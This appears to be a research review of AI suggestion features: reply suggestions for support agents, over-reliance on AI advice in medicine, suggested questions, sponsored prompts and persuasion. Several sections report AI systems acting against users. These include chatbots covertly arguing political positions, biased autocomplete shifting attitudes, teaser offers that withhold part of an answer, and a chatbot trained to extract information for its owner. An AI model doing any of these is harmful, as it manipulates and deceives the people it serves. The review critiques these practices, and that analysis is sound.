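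Over the first five months, the agents who had been most reluctant to follow suggestions came to follow more of them, apparently because they found them useful. However, the best agents increased how often they followed suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance. It could also leave later versions of the tool with fewer new solutions to learn from, because they learn from the best agents' conversations, which may now contain the tool's own suggestions. The researchers found no decline in the tool's benefit during the study, since agents who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

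The tool occasionally failed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, which made it possible to test whether agents had become dependent on it. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats roughly 15–25% faster than before they had it. Agents who lost the tool after three months were much faster than before, but those who lost it after one month were not.

Only agents who had followed many suggestions from the start showed this lasting improvement. Those who had mostly ignored the tool were no faster during outages than before they got it. This is probably because agents who try an unfamiliar reply see how the customer reacts and can use the reply again later. Outages were rare, though, and may have coincided with different kinds of problems. The researchers also had data only on the length of these chats, so they couldn't tell whether the agents solved as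 many problems.

This result seems to conflict with the trials that Nachez reports, in which people did worse once researchers took their AI away. This may be because a support agent has to fit each suggestion into a live conversation and deal with the response, whereas participants in those trials could copy a complete answer. GPS navigation falls between the two, since the driver carries out every step but doesn't have to work out the route. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that people learn less about an area when they follow GPS directions than when they use a map.

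There is less evidence from medicine than the concern might suggest. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) describes fears that trainees will stop generating their own lists of possible diagnoses. The warnings about trainees accepting output too early come from opinion pieces and surveys, which can't show that anyone has lost a skill.

### Suggested messages to an assistant

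Suggested replies save the agent typing. Suggested questions have a different purpose, which is to help people get more out of an assistant. Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, tested this with 31 crowdworkers who wrote replies to questions about iPhones, such as how to export health data automatically. Everyone had a document that contained the answer. Each person worked in four ways, with a different question each time:

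- with the document alone
- with GPT-4 as a chat assistant too
- with the assistant and three suggested messages, which asked it what it could help with, to paraphrase the question, or to summarise the document
- with the assistant and a list of key sentences from the document

Another 106 people then compared pairs of replies, including some that GPT-4 had written by itself, without knowing how each had been written. The researchers used the Elo system from chess to turn these choices into ratings with an average of 1,500.

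| How the reply was written | Average rating, all replies | Average rating, best seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 1,592 | 1,592 |
| Person, assistant and suggested messages | 1,525 | 1,645 |
| Person with the document alone | 1,501 | 1,617 |
| Person and assistant | 1,486 | 1,639 |
| Person, assistant and key sentences | 1,467 | 1,623 |

Suggested messages did best of the four ways of working, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers gave some weight to the last column, where people with suggested messages beat GPT-4 alone. That comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because it includes all seven of GPT-4's replies but only the best seven of 31 from each other group.

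People did send the assistant more messages when they had the suggested messages than when they had the key sentences, and they got more successful answers. But 115 of the assistant's 126 answers were successful, so the number of successes mostly reflects how many messages people sent. Getting people to use the assistant more may still be useful, since 8 of 12 participants in a preliminary study had skipped it in at least one task, and many didn't know what to ask. One participant in the main experiment said that the buttons "gave me a good starting point".

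Older experiments gave people chatbot replies that they could send to someone else. In *Response Quality in Human-chatbot Collaborative Systems* (2020), people with suggestions wrote better replies more efficiently than people working alone, although the replies were less fluent and sounded less human. In *Evaluating Human-AI Hybrid Conversational Systems with Chatbot Message Suggestions* (Gao and Jiang, 2021), crowdworkers tried 20 versions of such a system. Suggestions saved time even when they came from a poor chatbot, but people using a poor chatbot sent worse replies than people with no suggestions, so they evidently used bad suggestions that they were free to ignore.

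### What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance is following a wrong suggestion when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Under-reliance is rejecting a suggestion that would have improved the result. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it as a tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first identified it in aviation.

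Suppose a customer's bank has sent them a fraud alert, and a support tool wrongly suggests the reply "Please update your card". An agent who sends it just after the customer has mentioned the alert shows automation bias. If the customer hasn't mentioned it, the agent may have had no way of knowing the reply was wrong.

Many studies use a looser definition. For example, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect predictions from an AI. This is easier to measure but can exaggerate the problem, because some people would have made the same mistake without the AI.

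In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant listened and displayed likely diagnoses, questions to ask the patient and examinations to perform. In the others, it produced diagnoses in the background but showed the doctor nothing.

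When the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Under the looser definition, all 55.8% would count as over-reliance, but the display accounts for only about 17 percentage points of it, and even that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

The assistant was useful overall. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with it, which would be a serious problem in a busy clinic. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary practice, because the cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors couldn't look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. It's also unclear from the study whether the suggested questions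 helped, because they always appeared with the diagnoses.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

The most direct way to study over-reliance is to give people deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT.

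Half the doctors could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps the doctor proposed.

Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors given some flawed recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the second group probably didn't see the errors.

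Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so this loss combines the harm from bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice. Only the harm is over-reliance in the strict sense.

Other research suggests that incorrect recommendations do harm people's decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their unaided accuracy. Correct AI recommendations made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect ones lowered their accuracy below the unaided level.

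Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The review warns against applying these figures to practice, because no real AI was involved. Still, together with the results from support desks, they suggest that the people who gain most from correct suggestions are also the most likely to follow wrong ones.

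These experiments used far more errors than a useful product would make, so they can't show whether suggestions do more good than harm. That depends on the error rate *e*:

average effect = (1 − *e*) × gain from right suggestions − *e* × loss from wrong ones

Suppose a right suggestion raises the chance of a good decision by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30. Suggestions then help on average if fewer than 25% are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the average gain is 8 points. If half are wrong, as they were for doctors who saw flawed recommendations in the Pakistani trial, the average loss is 10 points.

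### Good advice that people don't use

Under-reliance gets less attention because people don't notice the help they missed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so the doctors with access to it missed most of the benefit.

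They may have seen good advice and rejected it, or they may have asked the model questions that didn't produce good advice. Suggested questions could solve only the second problem, and the trial's overall scores can't show which one occurred.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of more than 100 experiments, in which a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Their own study doesn't contradict this, because it compared agents with and without the tool and never tested the tool alone.

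### From wrong answers to wrong steps

Much of the newest research on over-reliance is about answers from AI. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people to answer questions using short videos. Some had only the videos, and others also had an AI assistant that could process them. For one group, the assistant was reliable for two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third without warning.

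The researchers recorded whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. Among those who hadn't, accuracy was about 20% with the deceptive assistant, roughly 30 points lower than with no assistant. Among those who had, it was only 5–9 points lower. People chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general, so watching may not explain the whole difference.

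Many people skipped the check, though it would have taken at most a few minutes. In the deceptive round, they answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones without watching the relevant part. Skipping it was understandable because the assistant had been right before and had saved them time. With a reliable assistant, people finished 10% faster with short videos and 25% faster with longer ones.

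People were also no less confident when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a reliable one or a deceptive one. A company therefore can't detect over-reliance by asking users how confident they feel.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it had a warm conversational style than when it was neutral. The 199 participants each got six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer beside each one. The answers were wrong half the time, and participants could use any other source to check them.

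A browser extension recorded which other sites participants visited. Whether people checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Most people who use a "check this answer" link would probably have checked anyway.

Suggested steps differ from answers in ways that could make over-reliance either less or more likely. People can often tell from the result that a step was wrong. If a customer clicks "Update my card" and the payment fails again, they know the problem is something else. A poor suggested question may waste only a few seconds, because the person can read the reply and ask something better.

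Other poor steps never look wrong. A customer who clicks "Talk to a person" and waits twenty minutes may be grateful for the help, without knowing that correcting one digit would have solved the problem immediately. Users can't check a step by watching something like the video, because they would need to know what would have happened after a different step. The percentages from these experiments therefore don't carry over to suggested steps, but the tendency to skip checks and the weak link between confidence and accuracy probably do.

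### What reduces over-reliance

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training in being critical of AI, and that was not enough by itself. Explanations can backfire too, even though they give people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from a fictional AI. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources.

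| Feature of the answer | Effect on accepting right answers | Effect on accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Increased it | Increased it |
| Sources | Increased it, but by less | Reduced it |

People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so readers can't count on a contradiction to alert them. Explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

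A company that adds a reason to each suggested step should therefore expect people to follow more of its suggestions, including the bad ones. Showing the evidence seems safer. An assistant that suggests "Update my card", for example, could also show the bank's message that the card number was invalid. If the message instead reported suspected fraud, the customer would see that the suggestion didn't fit. Kim and colleagues tested only answers, not suggested steps, so showing evidence for steps still needs testing.

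Showing uncertainty about each case also looks promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was an average from three language models of different families.

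Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The errors may also have been easy for the traffic light to catch, because the researchers had planted them and other language models could probably detect them as out of place. When a model makes its own mistake, similar models may make the same one, leaving the light green.

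Warnings can also lead people to reject good advice. The 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong recommendations, and half of them were wrong. Suppose the cues raised scores by 17.2 points when the recommendation was wrong and lowered them by 2 points when it was right. The average gain would then be 7.6 points, as in the trial. With only one recommendation in 20 wrong, the same cues would lower the average score by about 1 point:

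0.05 × 17.2 − 0.95 × 2 ≈ −1.0

In this example, the cues are worth showing only if more than about 10% of recommendations are wrong. A team should therefore test a warning at its own product's error rate and separately measure how often people reject good suggestions.

Another possible remedy is to have people decide for themselves before they see the suggestion. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants chose an answer before they talked to the model, but they often gave it up for a wrong one anyway. Deciding first may still have protected some of them from over-reliance.

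Deciding before seeing a suggestion also takes time, which would cancel part of the time that support agents saved with suggested replies. It makes little sense for suggested questions, because many of the people who need them don't know what to ask. It is better suited to decisions such as a diagnosis, where an expert can form a view and a mistake is serious. Recording the decisions made before and after the suggestion also makes it possible to measure how often the suggestion turned a right decision into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse.

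Only weak evidence suggests that offering people several options instead of one encourages them to compare the options. In *Response Quality in Human-chatbot Collaborative Systems*, a single suggestion worked best, and showing more made people less efficient. By contrast, Giacchetta and colleagues found that a short list of likely answers raised people's accuracy on an image task, while a single prediction lowered it on an email task. The two tasks also differed in most other ways, so the list may not explain the difference in accuracy.

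More options also help only if one of them is right. If a customer needs to call their bank because it suspects fraud, offering "Update my card", "Use another card" and "Try again" doesn't help.

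## Can suggested questions mislead people, and who gains from them?

A suggested question can mislead someone even if the assistant answers it accurately. The question may contain a false assumption, or the list of suggestions may leave out the question the person most needs. An offer of further help at the end of an answer can also mislead if the assistant has held back part of the answer so that it has something left to offer.

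### Three ways to mislead

A suggested question can mislead people when it has a false premise. Suppose a customer's payment fails because their card has expired, but the assistant suggests "How do I lift the fraud block on my card?" If the customer doesn't know why the payment failed, they may believe there is a block before reading any answer, because the company seems to know about one. A clicked question counts as the customer's own words, so the assistant may then treat its own mistake as the customer's report of a fraud alert.

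According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The change will help with suggested questions only if the assistant examines a clicked question as carefully as a typed one.

A one-sided list is harder to detect. Suppose a customer is thinking of cancelling a subscription and sees three buttons: "What would I lose by cancelling?", "Can I pause instead?" and "Is there a discount if I stay?" All three questions are reasonable, and the assistant may answer them truthfully, but there is no button for "How do I cancel?" A quality check that scores suggestions one at a time, like the one Sun and colleagues built for their shopping assistant, could pass all three, because the bias is visible only when someone considers which questions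 are missing.

When an assistant withholds part of an answer, it usually does so in a closing offer. It might explain that the bank declined the payment, then add, "There's one simple fix that most people miss. Want to know what it is?" If the fix is to phone the bank, it belonged in the answer. An honest offer proposes extra work, such as drafting a message to the bank. One test is whether the customer could have solved the problem without accepting the offer. The TechRadar writer who spent half an hour on celebrities' heart valves already had a complete answer, so that offer wasted time but withheld nothing important.

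### Cliffhangers that widen people's views

Leaving something unsaid can also get people to think. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) used the cliffhanger, a technique from television series, on the theory that people feel an urge to finish what they have started. The researchers recruited 300 people in Japan and included 282 in the analysis. Each person used a chatbot to form opinions on three topics from school debating competitions, then wrote down those opinions with reasons.

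The researchers randomly assigned people to four versions of the chatbot, which differed in how the first answer on each topic ended. One version added nothing. Another summarised the views of a likely supporter and a likely opponent in a line each. The cliffhanger version mentioned that such a supporter and opponent existed but didn't give their reasons. The last version added links that people could click to get those reasons.

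| End of the first answer | Questions per topic | Time per topic | Share of possible viewpoints in the written opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 3.56 | 567 seconds | 42.1% |
| Both views summarised | 3.54 | 532 seconds | 47.1% |
| Both sides mentioned, reasons withheld | 4.27 | 680 seconds | 47.0% |
| Reasons withheld, with links | 4.96 | 574 seconds | No significant gain over the first row |

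People who got the cliffhanger asked more questions and covered more viewpoints than people who got the plain answer, and both differences were statistically significant. People who read the two summaries covered as many viewpoints on average as the cliffhanger group, and took about two and a half minutes less. Their gain in viewpoints over the plain-answer group wasn't statistically significant, so it's unclear from this study how well summaries work. But the study provides no evidence that withholding the reasons broadens people's opinions more than stating them does.

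The version with links produced the most questions, so a company that counted questions would have picked it as the best. But its users' viewpoints were not significantly broader than those of people with the plain chatbot.

Each cliffhanger in this study also mentioned both a supporter and an opponent. The same technique might narrow people's opinions if the chatbot mentioned only supporters, but the researchers didn't test that. They counted the viewpoints in each opinion and didn't judge whether the opinion was well founded.

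### Search suggestions and votes

The most alarming figures on suggestions come from research on search engines. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony for a US Senate hearing, includes a manuscript reporting five experiments on the suggestions that appear while someone types a search. The first four measured only which suggestions people chose, and negative ones attracted the most clicks. In the first, 609 people saw lists of four suggestions about candidates for vice-president, with a fifth option to type their own search. When a list included the candidate's name followed by "scandal", people chose that suggestion 41.6% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

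The fifth experiment measured votes, using the 2010 Australian election so that the 340 American participants would have no firm opinions about the candidates. The participants read a short description of each candidate, said how they would vote, researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google, and then voted again.

Three of the four groups had to click a suggestion before they could see any results. The search engine first ranked pages favouring a candidate if they clicked a positive suggestion about that candidate, or pages favouring the opponent if they clicked a negative one. The remaining group went directly to results that favoured one candidate.

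| Suggestions shown about a candidate | People | Change in the number voting for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with favourable results | 83 | +39.6% |
| Four positive | 91 | +48.9% |
| Four negative | 82 | −40.5% |
| Three positive and one negative | 84 | −7.5% |

Biased results shifted votes by 39.6% even without suggestions. The four positive suggestions may have added a little, but the researchers had expected the first two groups to shift by similar amounts because both saw the same results. No group clicked a suggestion and then saw neutral results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the pages they led to.

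In the last row, a single negative suggestion attracted 45.2% of the clicks and sent those people to pages that favoured the opponent, which roughly cancelled the shift the positive suggestions would have caused. A chatbot's suggested question could have a similar effect, even without biased rankings. If someone clicks "What scandals has this candidate been involved in?", an accurate answer will still be mostly about scandals.

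The manuscript claims that manipulating suggestions could in theory turn an even split among undecided voters into a split of more than 90 to 10. The results don't support this. If 50 out of 100 people favour a candidate, an increase of 48.9% brings the total to about 74. The manuscript gets above 90 by adding the shifts in the first two rows of the table, although the rows cover different groups of people and the first group saw no suggestions.

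The research began with reports in 2016 that Google showed fewer negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton than Bing and Yahoo did. Screenshots in the manuscript show such a difference. Google denied altering suggestions to favour any candidate and said it kept disparaging suggestions from appearing with a person's name, though the manuscript lists exceptions. The manuscript takes no position on how the difference arose, but in the testimony Epstein asserts that Google alone shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton. An experiment on an Australian election can't establish that claim or show what anyone at Google intended.

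### Autocomplete that argues

Some suggestions contain an argument. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on public issues. Some had an assistant that proposed the next phrase as they typed, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution.

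*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and this had less effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its text. Those people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a low acceptance rate doesn't rule out influence.

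In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before the participants wrote about one of four topics, including fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The opinions of people who had the assistant again shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not. Few people noticed the bias. According to Science News, about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

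These suggestions were arguments that people could use as their own words, whereas most suggested questions don't take a side. The closest equivalent is a question with a contested premise, such as "Why does the death penalty violate the Constitution?" Its effect might be weaker, since clicking a button takes much less thought than writing an essay around a suggestion. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so it is unclear how long the shift lasted.

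### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers in these experiments assigned the topic, so everyone had to think about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they began the experiment by randomly assigning the voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

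For one group, the chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one open conversation moved them by 0.49. Covert argument shifted the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points.

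The shift from the open conversation was about as large as the one from biased autocomplete. The comparison is rough because the experiments covered different issues, but in both cases people spent several minutes working on the topic. In the covert group, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned. Where it did come up, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

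The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more. A passing mention in a conversation about something else may be too weak to persuade many people.

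In the same study, suggested topics may have helped the chatbot bring up basic income with more people. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the covert group. The researchers therefore added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and, a week later, began suggesting economic and financial topics on the chatbot's home page. By the end of the eight weeks, the share had risen to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching that level would have taken 11 more weeks.

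All three groups got the same suggestions, so the experiment didn't test whether suggestions change opinions. It also can't separate the effect of the suggested topics from that of the news story. But the result suggests that a company could use suggested questions to get users to raise a subject that its chatbot has no opening to discuss. Someone who clicks "How would a basic income affect my budget?" has raised the subject, so a long answer about it won't seem out of place. That could make the conversation more like the open one, which was far more persuasive.

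People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. However, they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent a similar number of messages. Users' reactions may therefore do little to discourage companies from covert persuasion.

| Experiment | What people got | Main result | What it tested |
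|---|---|---|---|
| *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* | A hint that each side had supporters | More questions and more viewpoints | Suggestions |
| Epstein | Search suggestions that led to biased results | Votes shifted by 48.9%, compared with 39.6% without suggestions | Suggestions and arguments together |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | One-sided text to use in an essay | Nearly half a point out of five | Arguments in the form of suggestions |
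| Velez and colleagues, covert | Brief arguments within other conversations | 0.05 points out of five | Arguments |
| Velez and colleagues, open | One conversation about the issue | 0.49 points out of five | Arguments |

None of these experiments tested a one-sided list of suggested questions with accurate answers, which is probably the bias a company could defend most easily. Other research suggests that such a list could matter. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024, *Generative Echo Chamber?*) ran two experiments, with 115 and 213 people, and found that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched with a chatbot than with a conventional search engine. A chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. Leung and Urminsky (2025, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*) argue that narrow searches keep people from revising their beliefs and that broader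 searches help. If people prefer questions that fit what they already think, a system trained on clicks will learn to suggest them.

### Selling the next question

A company can profit from a suggestion by selling the space to an advertiser, without changing anyone's politics. Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot with room for one button, and earns nothing from the failed payment. "Update my card" saves users an average of 1.2 minutes each time it appears, as calculated earlier. A lender offers $2 per click for "Which credit card could I get today?", which 5% of people click and which we assume saves them no time. The company earns an average of 10 cents each time it shows the lender's button.

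To choose between the questions, the company has to decide what a user's time is worth. The lender's question ranks higher if the company values a minute at less than about 8 cents, and a company that ranks buttons by revenue alone gives the user's time no value. Some people whose cards have just failed also probably can't afford more debt.

Perplexity, an AI search company, began showing sponsored follow-up questions in 2024. Advertisers paid for a question to appear, but Perplexity's own software wrote the answer. This separation protected readers, but advertisers could still buy influence over what people asked. For example, a running-shoe company could direct readers to its most expensive products by sponsoring the question "What makes a carbon-plated shoe faster?", without editing the answer. Perplexity later dropped the format over concerns about trust.

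Amazon's sponsored prompts, which suggest questions about advertised products, have been generally available in the US since 25 March 2026.

The companies argue that such prompts help people discover what to ask, which is plausible. A shopper who has never bought a router may not know that older ones can't use the full speed of a new connection, and a manufacturer's question about speed could prevent a bad purchase. The preliminary study by Song and colleagues also provides evidence that people need this kind of help.

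But that evidence is about suggestions in general, not sponsored ones. An advertiser will pay for questions whose answers favor its product, and is unlikely to pay for "Is there a cheaper one that does the same job?" The whole list may therefore be one-sided even if each sponsored question is useful. A fair test would compare sponsored questions with the best unpaid ones, because an empty space is much easier to beat. It would also measure whether shoppers were still happy with their purchase a month later.

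### Teasers and the question of motive

No advertiser pays for an ordinary closing offer, but a company may still gain if people stay longer. When OpenAI reduced its chatbot's teasers in March 2026, it listed typical phrases in the release note but gave no reason for the teasers or the change. It also gave no figures on how common the teasers were before or after.

OpenAI may have trained the model to keep people talking, but the teasers could also have been unintended. Human raters may have preferred replies that ended with an offer, or the model may have picked up the style from clickbait in its training data. The teasers may also have been a side effect of an earlier fix. Less than two weeks before, OpenAI had updated the same model to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" that could interrupt a conversation, and a model trained to avoid dead ends might end too many replies with a hook. The release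 notes don't connect the two updates, so this explanation is also a guess.

OpenAI's decision to reduce the teasers is equally hard to interpret. The company may have acted because the teasers were bad for users, or because they annoyed people enough to drive them away. Either way, changing the phrasing solves only part of the problem, because an assistant can still leave out an important fact without using any of the phrases on OpenAI's list. Some offers that do use those phrases are also good, such as "If you want, I can draft the letter."

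Researchers sometimes say openly that a chatbot's questions are meant to benefit the company. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot that collects information for the company during ordinary conversations. In the paper's example, a user asks a commodity exchange's chatbot why the price of iron ore is still rising. The chatbot gives a short answer, then asks whether the user has been following stock levels. The user replies that there seems to be a serious backlog and that demand is weak. The exchange could use this information in its own pricing models.

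A clarifying question would help the chatbot respond, but this one serves the company. Huang and colleagues say explicitly that they are moving from usefulness to the user towards usefulness to the system's owner. They trained a small model to decide at each turn whether to probe for information, using rewards and penalties:

- a large reward if the user provides the information
- a penalty if the user refuses or seems annoyed, and a smaller one if the user ignores the question
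- a reward for waiting after a question that failed, which is larger if the user refused
- a heavy penalty for continuing to wait when the previous turn also produced nothing

The last rule stops the chatbot from avoiding refusals by never asking. Unlike the systems that learn when to say nothing, this chatbot therefore loses points if it only answers the user's questions. None of the listed rewards depends on whether the user understands why the chatbot is asking or gets anything in return.

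Huang and colleagues report that their system collected the information more often than the best alternative, in 39.5% fewer turns and with higher user satisfaction. Conversations ended once the chatbot had the information or after eight turns, so the number of turns measures how quickly the company got what it wanted, not how quickly the user did. Most of the users were simulated, and only six people took part. The study shows that timing methods developed to avoid annoying people can also be used to collect more information from them, though it doesn't show that any company has deployed such a system.

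### Rules on engagement

Developers' published guidance mostly favors users. In September 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, "No other objectives", that bars models from treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. A section added the following month discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. The August 2026 update added a section on being clear about what an assistant can and can't do, which should rule out offers the assistant can't carry out.

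The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 addresses engagement more directly. It says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and that it should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. A teaser fails that test, since few people would accept the offer if the assistant admitted that it had left something out to get them to reply.

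These documents describe how a model should behave, but they may not cover everything on the screen. A separate model may write the suggested questions, as at ByteDance, and a product team may train that model on clicks. An assistant could then follow its guidance in every reply while the buttons underneath encourage people to stay longer. A company could address this by applying the same rules to the suggested questions.

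### Whether labels help

Existing advertising law covers part of the problem. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission considers an advertisement deceptive if its format misleads people about whether it is an advertisement. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify each advertisement clearly and say who paid for it. An unlabeled sponsored question would therefore be legally risky. But these rules apply to advertising, and a company isn't selling advertising space when it suggests "Can I pause instead?" to a customer who wants to cancel.

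Evidence on whether warnings work is mixed. In experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) found that biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0% (*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*). Alerting people to the bias cut the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 13.8%. In a study of biased autocomplete, warnings made no difference. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, but their attitudes still shifted (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

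Timing may explain the difference. The search alerts appeared with the biased results, while the autocomplete warnings came before or after people wrote. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that people may need a warning when they see the biased suggestion. If so, a "Sponsored" label on the button should work better than a notice in the settings or the terms of service.

Even a well-placed label shows only who paid for a question. Shoppers still don't see which questions are missing, so they can't easily correct for the omission. If a list is one-sided, adding the missing question, such as "How do I cancel?" or "What are the arguments against this?", may help more than a label.

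Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same prompts over time and look for changes. They could also test suggested questions this way, by posing as customers who want to cancel and recording how often the assistant offers to tell them how. Because suggestions can depend on a person's history, auditors would need many different accounts or the company's records of what it showed to whom.
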